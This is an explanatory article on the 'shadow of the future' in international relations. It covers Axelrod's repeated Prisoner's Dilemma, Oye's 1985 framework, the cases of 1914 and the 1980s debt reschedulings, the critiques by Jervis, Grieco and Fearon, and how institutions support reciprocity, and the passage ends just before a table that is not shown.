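# The Shadow of the Future in International Relations: Cooperation Under Anarchy and Its Critics

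## Why repeated dealings can sustain cooperation without a government

The shadow of the future is the effect that expected later dealings have on a decision made now. In international relations, the phrase refers to an argument developed in the first half of the 1980s that self-interested states can still keep agreements with one another, because a state that cheats today will have to deal with its victim again tomorrow. Scholars have applied this argument, which comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to war, arms races, tariffs and debt. Its critics include James Fearon, who argued that a long future can delay agreement, and Joseph Grieco, who argued that states fear their partners' gains even when both sides benefit.

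In this literature, anarchy means only that states have no common government over them, not that their relations are disorderly. In *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy*, the opening essay of a 1985 symposium on the subject, Kenneth Oye pointed out that relations among states under the same anarchy include arms races and arms control, trade wars and tariff truces. Anarchy alone therefore cannot explain why states cooperate in some cases and not in others. But because no state can hand final control over its conduct to a higher authority, none can guarantee that it will keep its word, and the fear of a broken promise can block a deal that would leave everyone better off.

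States sometimes cooperate even though they have no government over them. Thomas Hobbes concluded in the seventeenth century that selfish individuals could not cooperate without a strong government. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) answered that the prospect of meeting again can partly substitute for a government, and the later literature built on his answer.

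### Cooperation and harmony

Cooperation here has the narrower meaning that Robert Keohane gave it in *After Hegemony* (1984). Governments cooperate when they adjust their policies to the actual or expected preferences of others, which they need to do only where their interests partly conflict. If each government's policy, pursued without regard for others, already helps them, there is harmony and nothing to negotiate. Trade requires cooperation even though consumers gain from cheap imports and producers from larger markets, because governments shield industries that would suffer from foreign competition. This protection shifts the harm to industries abroad, and governments have to bargain to bring the barriers down. A government that thought open markets were best for itself, whatever others did, would need no agreement to keep its own market open, but Oye observed that few people in trade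 ministries think this way.

Given this distinction, free trade between two states is evidence of cooperation only if at least one of them had a reason to restrict it.

### A single play of the Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of that temptation is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher invented around 1950 and A. W. Tucker formalized soon after. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In Axelrod's tariff example, a country cooperates by removing its barriers to the other country's goods and defects by keeping them. The table gives one side's payoffs, with that side's move written first.

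| | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | CC: R = 3 | CD: S = 0 |
| **Defect** | DC: T = 5 | DD: P = 1 |

If the other country opens its market, a government gets 3 by opening its own and 5 by keeping it closed. If the other country stays closed, the government gets 0 by opening and 1 by staying closed. Defecting, or staying closed, is better in both cases. The other government faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, although mutual cooperation (CC) would have given them 3 each. This happens even though neither has misunderstood anything, and a promise beforehand would not have helped because nobody can enforce it.

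Any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S lead to this result. Axelrod added a second requirement, that R exceed the average of T and S (here 3 against 2.5), so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. The two sides' payoffs need not be equal or in the same units, so the theory can cover states as unlike as a superpower and its small neighbor. A government also does not have to calculate as a single actor. Axelrod allowed that its tariff policy may result from bureaucratic infighting. The theory also assumes that neither player can eliminate the other or walk away, which is more troublesome because it fits trading partners better than enemies at war.

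### What the next round is worth

Now suppose the same two players expect to meet again. Axelrod's discount parameter, w, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the value of the next round relative to the present one. It is less than 1 because players care less about later payoffs and because the relationship may always end. If w is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81. One point in every round, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − w) in total, which is 10 in this case.

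The future can restrain a player only if the other side's later moves depend on what that player does now. The best-known strategy with this property is Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. Axelrod held a computer tournament in which game theorists submitted programs to play the repeated game against one another. Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest of the fourteen entries and won against a field that also included a random rule. Axelrod circulated the results and held a second round, which drew sixty-two entries from six countries. Tit for Tat won again, although some of the entries were attempts to improve on it.

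But a tournament result depends on which strategies enter, and Axelrod also proved that when the discount parameter w is high enough, no single strategy is best against every opponent. His more useful finding for a theory of states is a condition under which, once everyone plays Tit for Tat, no player can do better by switching to another strategy.

### Axelrod's condition

A player who always cooperates with a partner using Tit for Tat earns R in every round, for a total of R/(1 − w). Because Tit for Tat responds only to the other player's last move, the most effective challenge to it repeats a pattern of at most two moves. The two candidates are defecting in every round and alternating between defection and cooperation.

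One is to defect in every round. The player gets T once and then P for ever after, as the partner retaliates, for a total of T + wP/(1 − w). Cooperation does at least as well when

R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) and collecting terms gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each later round once cooperation has collapsed. The larger this later loss, the less patience cooperation requires.

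The other candidate is to defect and cooperate by turns. The player collects T, then takes S while the partner retaliates, then finds the partner cooperative again and collects T once more. Each two-round cycle is worth T + wS, and the whole series (T + wS)/(1 − w²). Cooperation does at least as well when

R/(1 − w) ≥ (T + wS)/(1 − w²),

which, after multiplying by (1 − w²), reduces to

w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

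Tit for Tat resists both permanent defection and alternating defection only if w is at least the higher of their two thresholds. With Axelrod's payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2 for permanent defection and (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3 for alternating defection, so w must be at least 2/3.

| w | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6.67 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.81 |
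| 2/3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |

If the next round counts 0.6 as much as the current one, a player facing tit for tat does worse by always defecting than by always cooperating, but better by alternating between the two. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation (R) from 3 to 4 lowers the weight needed to deter either strategy to 1/4. Larger gains from cooperation can therefore sustain it even when players give the future less weight.

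### Stable, but not inevitable

Axelrod called a strategy that passes this kind of test collectively stable. He mostly pictured a large population in which no newcomer with a different strategy can do better than the natives. He gave another reading in a note, which is more natural for two states. If one side has committed itself to Tit for Tat and w is high enough, the other can do no better than to play Tit for Tat too.

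Cooperation is still not inevitable, because permanent defection is also collectively stable, whatever the value of w. Against a partner who is certain to defect, a cooperative move earns S, and nothing later makes up for it. When w is 0.9, steady cooperation, worth 30 to each side, and steady hostility, worth 10, are both equilibria, meaning that neither side can do better by changing course alone. The condition on w determines whether cooperation can last once it exists, but not which of the two outcomes the players will reach.

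Axelrod offered a way out of mutual defection. A Tit for Tat player scores 9 against a permanent defector, while two defectors score 10 each and two Tit for Tat players score 30 each. A small group of Tit for Tat players therefore outscores the defectors once slightly under 5 percent of its members' dealings are with each other. The argument requires many players who meet in pairs, so it is of little help in a rivalry between two great powers, where neither has a like-minded third party to cooperate with.

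### The last round, in theory and in the laboratory

Repetition does not sustain cooperation if the players know when it will stop. Suppose both know that the tenth round is the last. Both defect in that round because nothing follows it. Cooperating in the ninth round therefore cannot secure cooperation in the tenth, so both defect in the ninth too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first. People do not follow it exactly. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the parameters of the game significantly affect how much people cooperate at the start, which would not happen if backward induction held.

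Oye answered the backward induction objection on factual grounds. Dealings between governments eventually end, but unlike in an experiment with a fixed endpoint, governments generally do not know which round will be the last, so the possibility of another round bears on every decision. Axelrod's w already allows for this, since it includes the chance that the relationship will break off. The reply disposes of the objection in most cases, but a milder form of the problem remains when a partner seems unlikely to last. Axelrod cites Caesar's account of how Pompey's allies deserted him once they thought his prospects hopeless. Even without knowing which round would be the last, they had reason to desert because w had fallen below the level that reciprocity requires.

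Experimenters imitate an open-ended future by telling subjects the probability that another round will follow, which corresponds to w. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, found 9 percent cooperation in single games and 38 percent when that probability was 3/4. Cooperation was also higher than in fixed-length games with the same expected number of rounds, so leaving the end open had a separate effect. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 papers with 2,415 subjects. For one set of payoffs, they estimated that players in their fifteenth repeated game open with cooperation about 20 percent of the time when the continuation probability is 0.105, 50 percent at 0.5 and 81 percent at 0.895. For beginners, the estimate rose only from 49 to 62 percent over the same range. Even where cooperation was an equilibrium,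 only about half of the subjects opened with it in their seventh game, compared with 14 percent where it was not. Doubt about the other player is part of the reason. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed that doubt by telling subjects they were playing a computer that would cooperate until they first defected and then always defect. First-round cooperation among students in their main laboratory sample rose from 10 percent at a continuation probability of 0.1 to 76 percent at 0.7, but across three samples only 1 to 3 percent of subjects played exactly as the theory prescribes. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023), in their review *Direct reciprocity among humans*, concluded that the theory describes well when people cooperate but has trouble predicting which strategies they use in open-ended games. They also warned against applying such results to real life, and that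 caution applies even more to governments than to the individuals they had in mind.

### From Axelrod to the 1985 symposium

Students of international politics were using the Prisoner's Dilemma before Axelrod ran the tournament. Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* examined situations in which the steps one state takes for its own safety threaten others. In Oye's summary, Jervis explained how the spread of offensive weapons and strategies raises the rewards of defection, and suggested that a superpower could buy defensive weapons instead, reducing both its own gain from a surprise attack and its adversary's fear of one. Jervis's argument was about payoffs; Axelrod (1981) introduced the theory of repetition in *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*, published in the *American Political Science Review*. His 1984 book took the theory to a wider public.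 Its opening pages include international examples such as tariff negotiations and the American response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

Keohane's book, published the same year, addressed a pressing case. The United States had led in building the postwar economic order, but by the early 1980s it was less dominant than in the 1950s. One school of thought held that cooperation depends on a dominant state, so the outlook after American decline was bleak. Keohane argued that shared interests could sustain cooperation without a dominant state, with the help of international regimes, which are the principles, norms, rules and procedures around which states' expectations converge on an issue. He cited Axelrod's work, among other studies, for the claim that threats and punishments combined with rewards work better than persuasion and good example alone. Also in 1984, Charles Lipson,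 writing in the journal *World Politics*, used the repeated game to ask why states cooperate more readily in economic affairs than in military ones.

The symposium followed in the same journal in October 1985 and came out as a book, *Cooperation under Anarchy*, in 1986. Oye's introduction proposed a single framework for security and economics, based on payoffs, expected future dealings and the number of states involved. It used elementary ideas from game theory but no proofs, because Oye, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, thought that an equilibrium only mathematicians can find may have little influence on what governments do. The contributors applied the framework to the outbreak of war in 1914, arms races, trade wars, the currency conflicts of the 1930s and the rescheduling of sovereign debts. Axelrod and Keohane wrote the closing essay.

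## The 1985 framework: payoffs, expected future dealings and number of states

Axelrod's condition on w applies to two players who face the same Prisoner's Dilemma in every round. Governments often rank the outcomes differently, face a decision they can make only once, or deal with a dozen partners at the same time. Oye built the symposium's framework on these three differences. Each helps explain why states cooperate or fail to, and states can sometimes change each of them.

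### Which game the states are playing

How hard it is to cooperate depends first on how each government ranks the four possible outcomes.

| Game | Ranking, best first | Obstacle to cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | DC > CC > DD > CD | Defecting pays whatever the other side does |
| Stag Hunt | CC > DC > DD > CD | Fear that the other side will defect |
| Chicken | DC > CC > CD > DD | Hope that the other side will give way |
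| Deadlock | DD > CC for at least one side | No shared gain exists |

Oye expected less cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in Stag Hunt or Chicken. In Stag Hunt, hunters have surrounded a stag, and all will eat well if everyone stays in place. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit eats lightly and lets the stag escape. Nobody wants to leave if the others will stay, so cooperation fails only through mistrust. In Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and a driver who swerves alone loses face. Each hopes the other will swerve, but both fear a collision more than embarrassment.

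Deadlock is different because the states have no common interest in cooperating. If both superpowers preferred an arms race to arms control, no treaty would suit them both. Repetition does not help either, because Tit for Tat relies on the threat of a return to mutual defection, which at least one side in Deadlock would welcome. Oye therefore passed on a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner, borrowed from a saying taught to medical students: on hearing hoofbeats, think of horses before zebras. An analyst who sees conflict should suspect Deadlock before asking why the states missed a common interest, and one who sees apparent cooperation should first check for harmony.

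Governments can sometimes change how the payoffs rank. Jervis had described in 1978 how a Prisoner's Dilemma can become a Stag Hunt, in which cooperation is easier, if the gains from mutual cooperation rise relative to the gains from exploitation. A state can also make its own defection less profitable. Stationing troops on an ally's threatened frontier reduces what it gains by abandoning the ally, and publicizing an agreement makes breaking it more damaging. But such commitments can leave a state more vulnerable if others defect. A country that lets its inefficient industries close gives convincing proof that it means to go on trading, and also suffers more if its partners shut their markets.

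The results can also be hard to predict. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson 1985) considers a state that builds defenses which make each of its rival's weapons 10 percent less effective. The rival might buy fewer weapons because each one now achieves less, or it might buy more to make up for the lost effectiveness.

### What makes a game repeated

Oye set three requirements for treating a situation as a repeated game. The states must expect to keep dealing with each other, which he thought true of nearly everything in international politics short of global nuclear war. The payoffs must stay much the same from one round to the next, a far more restrictive condition. And governments must give later payoffs enough weight. A leader in a final term is less likely to do so than one seeking reelection or sure of it.

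The argument about expected future dealings requires stable payoffs, so it does not cover some of the most important decisions. A government that sets its military budget this year will face a similar choice next year, but a surprise attack launched when attackers have the advantage changes what both sides can do afterward. Currency policy varies in the same way. Under a gold-exchange standard, central banks hold other countries' currencies as reserves, and a devaluation causes a large one-time loss for whoever holds the devalued currency. Under floating rates with small reserves, no single movement does comparable damage, so governments can respond to one another over many rounds.

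Even when a game meets all three requirements, a longer future may not favor cooperation. In Chicken, a driver may refuse to swerve today to make the other driver swerve from then on. Suppose a driver gets 3 in each round if both swerve, 4 if only the other swerves, 1 if only he swerves, and 0 if they collide, and that w is 0.9. If both always swerve, each gets 30. If a driver accepts one collision and the other then gives way in every later round, he gets 0 followed by 4 each time, for a total of 36. If w were 0.5, the same gamble would bring only 4, against 6 for steady swerving, so the gamble becomes more attractive as drivers care more about the future. Oye's remedy was reciprocity. If the other driver credibly promises to meet every refusal with a refusal, a driver who keeps refusing gets 4 once and then only collisions.

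States can also create repeated dealings where few existed. Oye's example, which draws on Schelling and Axelrod, is a sale of a billion barrels of oil for thirty billion dollars. In a single exchange, whichever side performs first risks losing everything. If the parties divide the sale into a hundred deliveries of ten million barrels, each for 300 million dollars, a cheater can steal only one installment and forfeits the profit on the rest. Both sides still know which delivery is the last, so the last-round problem remains, but either side can gain less by cheating at the end. The same method can make it easier to reduce arms or withdraw from territory. If a decision is hard to divide, governments can link it to another issue on which they deal regularly.

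Reciprocity also depends on a government's ability to see what its partner has done and to respond in kind. The United States and the Soviet Union held very different views of what violated détente, the relaxation of tensions whose terms they had set out in the Basic Principles Agreement of 1972. The United States and the European Community disagreed over whether domestic aid to particular industries was a hidden export subsidy. Even when a government knows what its partner did, domestic opposition may prevent it from responding in kind. Arms suppliers resist cancelling a weapon even when a rival has shown restraint, and industries that compete with imports resist lower trade barriers even when another country has just lowered its own.

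### Why numbers matter

Between two states, Tit for Tat punishes only the offender. Oye illustrated the problem in larger groups with an example of twenty prisoners, any one of whom can convict all the others by confessing. If one confesses, the rest can retaliate only by confessing in a later round, which harms the prisoners who kept silent as much as the one who confessed. Those prisoners may then retaliate too, spreading the defection that the strategy was meant to contain. The European alliances of 1914 had the same problem, because retaliation against one member amounted to retaliation against all. If members decline to retaliate because of this harm, any of them can enjoy the benefits of an agreement without keeping it.

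Larger groups are also more likely to include a state that cares little about the future, misreads its partners or cannot control its own policy. If each state independently has a 95 percent chance of being a reliable partner, the chance that all are reliable is about 90 percent for two states and about 36 percent for twenty. Finding a common interest is also harder in a larger group. Oye compared the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which two governments could settle between them, with 1914, when diplomats had to work out who the significant parties were and what each wanted.

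One response is to create international regimes that can single out violators for punishment. Another is to make agreements among fewer states, but this usually brings smaller gains, as when countries open trade within a region instead of worldwide. Smaller agreements can also hurt outsiders. As countries formed exclusive trading zones in the 1930s, Britain sought preferential access to its empire and tried to undermine preferential agreements between other countries. Some goals can't be achieved through smaller agreements. A country can offer market access to one partner and withhold it from others, but a strategic embargo fails if a single supplier sells the critical technology.

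### Germany in 1914 and the banks in the 1980s

Axelrod and Keohane, in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), divided the shadow of the future into four factors: long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about what others are doing, and quick feedback when others change course. The horizon and the stakes determine how a defector's later losses compare with its immediate gain. Information and feedback determine whether its partners will notice in time to punish it. Axelrod and Keohane illustrated the argument by contrasting Germany's decision for war in 1914 with banks' debt negotiations in the 1980s.

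Some German leaders in 1914 believed that a continental war would permanently solve their country's security problems by redistributing power and territory in Europe. If they were right, Germany's rivals would be unable to retaliate effectively later. The stakes were also irregular, because an army that struck before its enemies had fully mobilized seemed likely to gain an advantage that no ordinary diplomatic move could bring. The prospect of reciprocity therefore did almost nothing to restrain these leaders.

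Information was also poor. Van Evera argues in *Why Cooperation Failed in 1914* that Europeans before the war exaggerated the power of offensive strategies and overestimated their neighbors' hostility. Feedback was quick in the final days, but it did not help. Russia ordered general mobilization on July 30, and Germany sent it an ultimatum the next day and declared war on August 1. Quick feedback supports cooperation when a government can answer a defection with a limited penalty, but in 1914 governments responded by preparing faster for a war in which striking first seemed to matter.

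The debt negotiations had a different structure. Lipson (1985) recorded in *Bankers' Dilemmas* that developing countries paid nearly 40 billion dollars in interest and principal in 1977 and about four times as much in 1984. When a country could not pay, its creditors had to agree on a rescheduling, which postponed repayments and might require them to lend more. Any one bank could protect itself by cutting its exposure while the others kept lending, but if many banks did so, default was certain. Hundreds of banks took part in each rescheduling, so cooperation should have been very difficult on Oye's third dimension, the number of players. The large banks nevertheless reached agreements.

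Most large banks had long time horizons because they were permanent fixtures of the international capital market and expected to deal with one another, and with the borrowers, repeatedly. Axelrod and Keohane added that Argentina, Brazil and Mexico were large and potentially wealthy, so banks had future profits to consider as well as old loans. These governments' position would have been stronger still if they could have promised to favor helpful banks later, but they could not bind their successors. Feedback was fast because the banks dealt with one another daily and could soon return a favor or an injury.

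The other two factors were weaker. Axelrod and Keohane acknowledged that the stakes jumped when a rescheduling deadline approached, and information was also imperfect. In the main Mexican rescheduling, creditors agreed to increase their loans by 7 percent, but according to an account that Lipson quotes, the banking systems of Japan, France and Switzerland all disputed the figures for what they had already lent. The banks still cooperated despite the uneven stakes and disputed figures, perhaps because their time horizons were so long.

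Comparing banks within the same crisis is more informative than the comparison with 1914, because far fewer other things differ. Lipson found that smaller banks, which lacked the large banks' international ties, were more likely to hold out. The toughest battles over new credit for Mexico were with banks in the southwestern United States, whose Mexican loans had mostly supported local trade. The theory predicts this for creditors with little future business at stake. But these banks also had bad energy loans, which made them less able to lend more, whatever they expected of the future. The large banks eventually used domestic ties to get the small banks to agree, occasionally with support from central banks. Because the creditors were subject to governments, their success is only indirect evidence about cooperation between states, which have no government above them.

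### Why security should be harder

Axelrod and Keohane concluded from this contrast that the shadow of the future distinguishes military from economic affairs more sharply than payoffs do. In economic dealings, neither side can usually eliminate the other or transform the game with a single move, so a government that cheats must expect retaliation. In military affairs, a successful first strike may destroy the victim's ability to retaliate. Axelrod's theory requires the assumption that players cannot eliminate each other, which is therefore least safe in military affairs, where states have the most to lose.

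Arms control could have the advantage over trade in information and feedback. Military secrecy hides a good deal, but governments can also conceal trade barriers in domestic regulations, and the effects of an economic agreement may take years to appear. Axelrod and Keohane observed that people were still arguing about who had gained from the Tokyo Round of trade negotiations, which ended in 1979, while the superpowers published lists of each other's weapons.

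### The other cases

The remaining essays give the framework mixed support. Jervis found that concerts, in which the great powers jointly manage their rivalries, seem to arise only after a war against a state that sought dominance. Such a war is not enough, since the Concert of Europe lasted from 1815 to 1854 but attempts after the two world wars collapsed. John Conybeare's study of trade wars includes a case that fits any simple version of the theory poorly, because England and the Hanseatic League, an association of northern European trading towns, dealt with each other continually without achieving robust cooperation. Conybeare also found that unequal power at first hindered a settlement between France and Italy in the late nineteenth century, and that the American Hawley-Smoot tariff of 1930 impeded cooperation because it affected many countries at once. Oye's study of the 1930s traced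 monetary relations from competitive devaluation, through bilateral and regional arrangements, to limited coordination under the Tripartite Stabilization Agreement of 1936.

Downs and colleagues compared unilateral restraint, tacit bargaining and formal negotiation as ways to slow an arms race. They also ran a simple simulation to see how sensitive Tit for Tat is to errors in reading a rival's moves or controlling one's own. With Axelrod's payoffs, two Tit for Tat players who always cooperate each average 3 points a round. If one mistakes a cooperative move for a defection, it retaliates, the other responds in kind, and they continue to take turns defecting, which lowers their average to 2.5. A further mistake can lead both to defect every round until another mistake ends the pattern. If every move has the same small chance of being misread, the players in the long run spend equal time in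 all four outcomes and average 2.25, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins.

Axelrod knew of this weakness and suggested that a player might do better to return slightly less than it receives. Later simulations by the sociologist Peter Kollock, which *Cooperative Strategies in Low Noise Environments* (1996) discusses, favored generous strategies over strict reciprocity when players sometimes misperceive each other. In an arms race, however, generosity is risky because the rival may be playing Deadlock. Downs and Rocke (1987), in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, therefore simulated three kinds of rival: one that reciprocates, one that keeps building whatever happens, and a cautious one that answers a concession with a smaller concession. The best strategy depended on how likely a state thought each kind to be. They also included a bias in how states perceive each other's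 moves, judging that a larger bias would have made tacit bargaining almost impossible and that a smaller one would have been historically naive. The prospects for reciprocity therefore depended on an assumption about perception that does not come from the theory.

### How much the cases prove

Axelrod and Keohane concluded that payoffs, the shadow of the future and the number of players explain cooperation and discord "to a considerable extent." Oye more modestly, and more accurately, called the six empirical essays a limited trial. The contributors did not sample cases at random, and Downs and colleagues studied only arms races that had not ended in war, so their evidence cannot show what distinguishes those races from the ones that did. Several cases also differ on all three dimensions at once. Oye wrote that the ideas Van Evera blamed for the First World War undermined every precondition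 for cooperation, so the 1914 case cannot show how much the shadow of the future mattered by itself.

Jervis had helped to found the approach, but in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation* (1988) he made the deeper criticism that it takes states' preferences as given, without asking how often states really face a Prisoner's Dilemma or how their preferences form and change. For example, he noted that the argument over whether détente was bound to fail can be restated as one over whether relaxed tensions were better for both superpowers than intense competition. If they were, détente was a missed opportunity that the theory should explain; otherwise, the superpowers were in Deadlock and had no opportunity to miss. An analyst who infers the preferences from the outcome will always find a game that fits.

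The contributors had partly anticipated this objection. Oye asked them to specify payoffs carefully, and several traced payoffs to ideology, domestic politics or economic conditions. But this supports much of Jervis's point, because whatever shaped the preferences then explains much of the outcome.

Jervis also argued that "cooperation" and "defection" are problematic concepts. In Axelrod's tournament, a program's move was one or the other by definition, but states often disagree about which label applies. Jervis called the treatment of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war a good litmus test of a writer's view of détente, since writers who examine the same Soviet conduct disagree about whether it broke the understanding with Washington. Oye had acknowledged such ambiguities and hoped that clearer rules and better monitoring would reduce them. However, rules are more likely to settle whether a country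 has exceeded a limit on missiles than whether its support for an ally in a distant war violates a general promise of restraint.

Axelrod and Keohane were closer to Jervis on perception than the dispute suggests, writing that perceptions are "always significant and often decisive." Later theorists have included perceptions in the models. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, distinguish uncertainty about an adversary's aims or strength, faulty observation of its actions, and uncertainty about what it believes. They analyze how these can produce spirals and cycles of conflict in a repeated game, even as the players gradually learn about each other.

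The shadow of the future is harder to measure in the historical cases because leaders' perceptions matter. In 1914, Germany's leaders expected a decisive victory and therefore saw a short future with their neighbors. That future was in fact long, since the neighbors fought back for more than four years and imposed terms on Germany afterward. To test the theory on 1914, a historian needs evidence, independent of the decision to fight, of what Germany's leaders expected.

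## How international institutions extend the shadow of the future, and why agreement may still be delayed

Institutions partly shape what governments expect of one another. Keohane argued that international regimes can lengthen the shadow of the future even though they have almost no power to punish, and he and Axelrod returned to the point in the symposium's closing essay. The argument is central to neoliberal institutionalism, the view that self-interested states can cooperate under anarchy and that institutions help them by supplying information and supporting reciprocity. Realists, including Grieco and John Mearsheimer, doubted that institutions could do much where states fear for their security. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepted that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, but argued that it also gives governments a reason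 to hold out for better terms before signing.

### The sanctioning problem

Reciprocity deters cheating only if a cheat can expect punishment. Axelrod and Keohane called the difficulty of arranging this the sanctioning problem, and it takes three forms. Governments may not know who has defected, as when a country disguises a trade barrier as a safety regulation. They may know but be unable to punish the offender without hurting others, as in Oye's example of the prisoners. Or no government may have enough reason to punish. Keohane pointed out that a violation can do great harm in total while hurting no single country much. Suppose an import quota costs each of twenty trading partners 10 million dollars, and retaliating would cost any one of them 15 million. The quota does 200 million dollars of damage, yet each partner would rather leave the retaliation to someone else.

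The banks that rescheduled developing countries' debts in the 1980s had the same problem, since a small bank that refused to lend hurt hundreds of other creditors a little. They dealt with it through a hierarchy in which a committee of large banks negotiated the terms and the smaller banks, in Lipson's account, had little choice except to ratify or reject them. Each bank's share of the new lending depended on what it had already lent, so the committee could trace a refusal to a particular bank. A large bank could then use its domestic business with that bank to put pressure on it without hurting anyone else. The large banks had reason to do this because they had larger stakes and long time horizons.

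The hierarchy turned one problem involving hundreds of banks into an agreement among a few large ones, followed by many dealings between pairs of banks, where reciprocity works best. Large regional banks carried messages between the biggest international banks and the smaller regional ones, but Lipson noted that they did not punish holdouts as part of this role. The banks also followed a norm of treating all creditors alike. Rumors occasionally circulated that someone had bought out a small bank to end its resistance, but Lipson concluded that any such deals were minor and secret. Open buy-outs would have given every small bank a reason to refuse.

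The same creditors rejected the debtors' request for a permanent forum on debt because they feared that debtors might control it and that it would encourage more requests to reschedule. An institution that helps one group cooperate can work against another, and Keohane never claimed that regimes necessarily make the world as a whole better off.

### What regimes do without enforcing their rules

Keohane explained the value of regimes by considering what happens when the conditions for a theorem of the economist Ronald Coase are not met. Suppose soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a nearby laundry. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to move its drying indoors. If the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can pay it something between the two sums to stop, and both gain. If the law protects the laundry, the factory pays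 to stop the soot itself, so the soot stops in either case. But Coase's result requires clear legal liability, perfect information and costless bargaining, all of which are missing in world politics. Keohane concluded that states will often miss deals that would benefit them all, and that they create regimes to supply some of what is missing.

Keohane thought information mattered most. A buyer who cannot tell a good used car from a bad one will not pay a good car's price, so some worthwhile sales never happen. Governments are similarly unsure whether a partner will keep its word. Keohane therefore saw an advantage in the leaky openness that American officials complained about. Partners can judge for themselves whether an open government means to comply, but a secretive government may fail to convince them even when it is sincere.

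The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade regime, shows how this can support reciprocity. Its rules prohibited discriminatory trade arrangements except under specific conditions, which gave members a common standard for identifying violations and justified retaliation by the injured party. Because the same rules covered many products, a breach on one could affect a government's dealings on others. In Keohane's example, makers of nuts and bolts press their government for import quotas. The quotas might be worth having on their own, but the government also wants foreign markets to open to its semiconductors, and its trading partners will remember the quotas when they discuss semiconductors. This makes the quota decision part of a repeated game.

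Even if nobody retaliates, a government may hesitate to break a rule for fear of setting a precedent. Keohane called precedent "a weak reed," because the offender bears only part of the harm when compliance declines in general. He put more weight on reputation, because a government with a record of breaking rules finds it harder to make new agreements and bears that harm alone.

The GATT's history partly supports this argument. According to Keohane, members had used its provisions for retaliation only once, and ineffectively, so fear of authorized penalties cannot explain much of their compliance. Yet governments did not abandon the rules wholesale during the economic disruptions of the 1970s and early 1980s. Washington protected American manufacturers mainly through "voluntary" export restraints negotiated with foreign suppliers, although import quotas would have required no negotiation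 and kept more of the profit at home. American officials evidently wanted to avoid openly violating the rules. But the restraints were still protectionist, so the evidence that the rules affected the form of protection is stronger than the evidence that they affected its amount.

Keohane also argued that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. Building one may take a dominant state or a sudden crisis. Once officials have working procedures and know their foreign counterparts, keeping an imperfect regime usually takes less effort than building a new one. This was his main reason for expecting cooperation to outlast American dominance.

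### Linking issues, and where reciprocity fails

Regimes can also help governments trade a concession on one issue for a concession on another. Within each government, the ministry that gives something up is rarely the one that benefits, so it will resist the trade. If a regime groups related issues, the same officials at home tend to handle them and can weigh a loss on one against a gain on another. Keohane added that this grouping may make trades between different regimes harder. Linking issues is also risky, because a dispute over one can damage cooperation on the rest.

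Reciprocity can also cause problems. One retaliation can provoke another, as happened between the Tit for Tat players who misread a move. Agreed rules on what counts as a violation, and on how far a penalty may go, make such cycles less likely. They do less to stop governments from holding back concessions to trade later. A government that expects something in return for a tariff cut has a reason to withhold even a cut it would like to make anyway. And the longer the eventual agreement will last, the more a government can gain by waiting for better terms.

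### Bargaining first, enforcement afterward

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma leaves out this bargaining because its players already know what cooperation consists of. Fearon observed that there are nearly always many ways to write a trade or arms treaty, and that governments have to settle on one before anyone can cheat on it. His model therefore has two phases. In the first, two states bargain over two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. Each loses more the longer they go without an agreement, and the bargaining ends when one gives way. In the second, they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the deal they chose determines what each gets from mutual cooperation.

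In this second, enforcement phase, a state that cheats gains until its partner finds out, after which both defect permanently. Let w be the present value of a point received after the time it takes to detect cheating. Fearon's condition for keeping the deal is Axelrod's condition for deterring permanent defection, w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Greater concern for the future raises w, as does better monitoring, which shortens the time to detection. The state with the worse deal has a lower R and is therefore more tempted to cheat, so a lopsided deal is harder to enforce.

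In the bargaining phase, however, a longer shadow of the future can delay agreement. A state that holds out goes longer without an agreement for a chance that the other side will give way. If the other side does, the state gains the difference between the better deal and the worse one, added up over the life of the agreement, so the gain grows as states give the future more weight. In one of Fearon's examples, each state gets −5 a year without an agreement, 0 under the worse deal and 1 under the better deal. If both discount the future by 10 percent a year, the gain is worth 1/0.1 = 10. A state loses 5 for each year it holds out, so waiting is worthwhile only if the other side gives way at a rate of at least 0.5 a year. In the slowest equilibrium, each side gives way at exactly this rate, which leaves the other indifferent between conceding and waiting. The two rates add up to 1 a year, so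 the average delay is one year. If the discount rate falls to 5 percent, the gain is worth 20, each side gives way half as often, and the average delay doubles to two years.

The table extends the example. Its last column gives the longest detection time at which both deals remain enforceable, assuming that a state that cheats gains 20 a year until its partner finds out.

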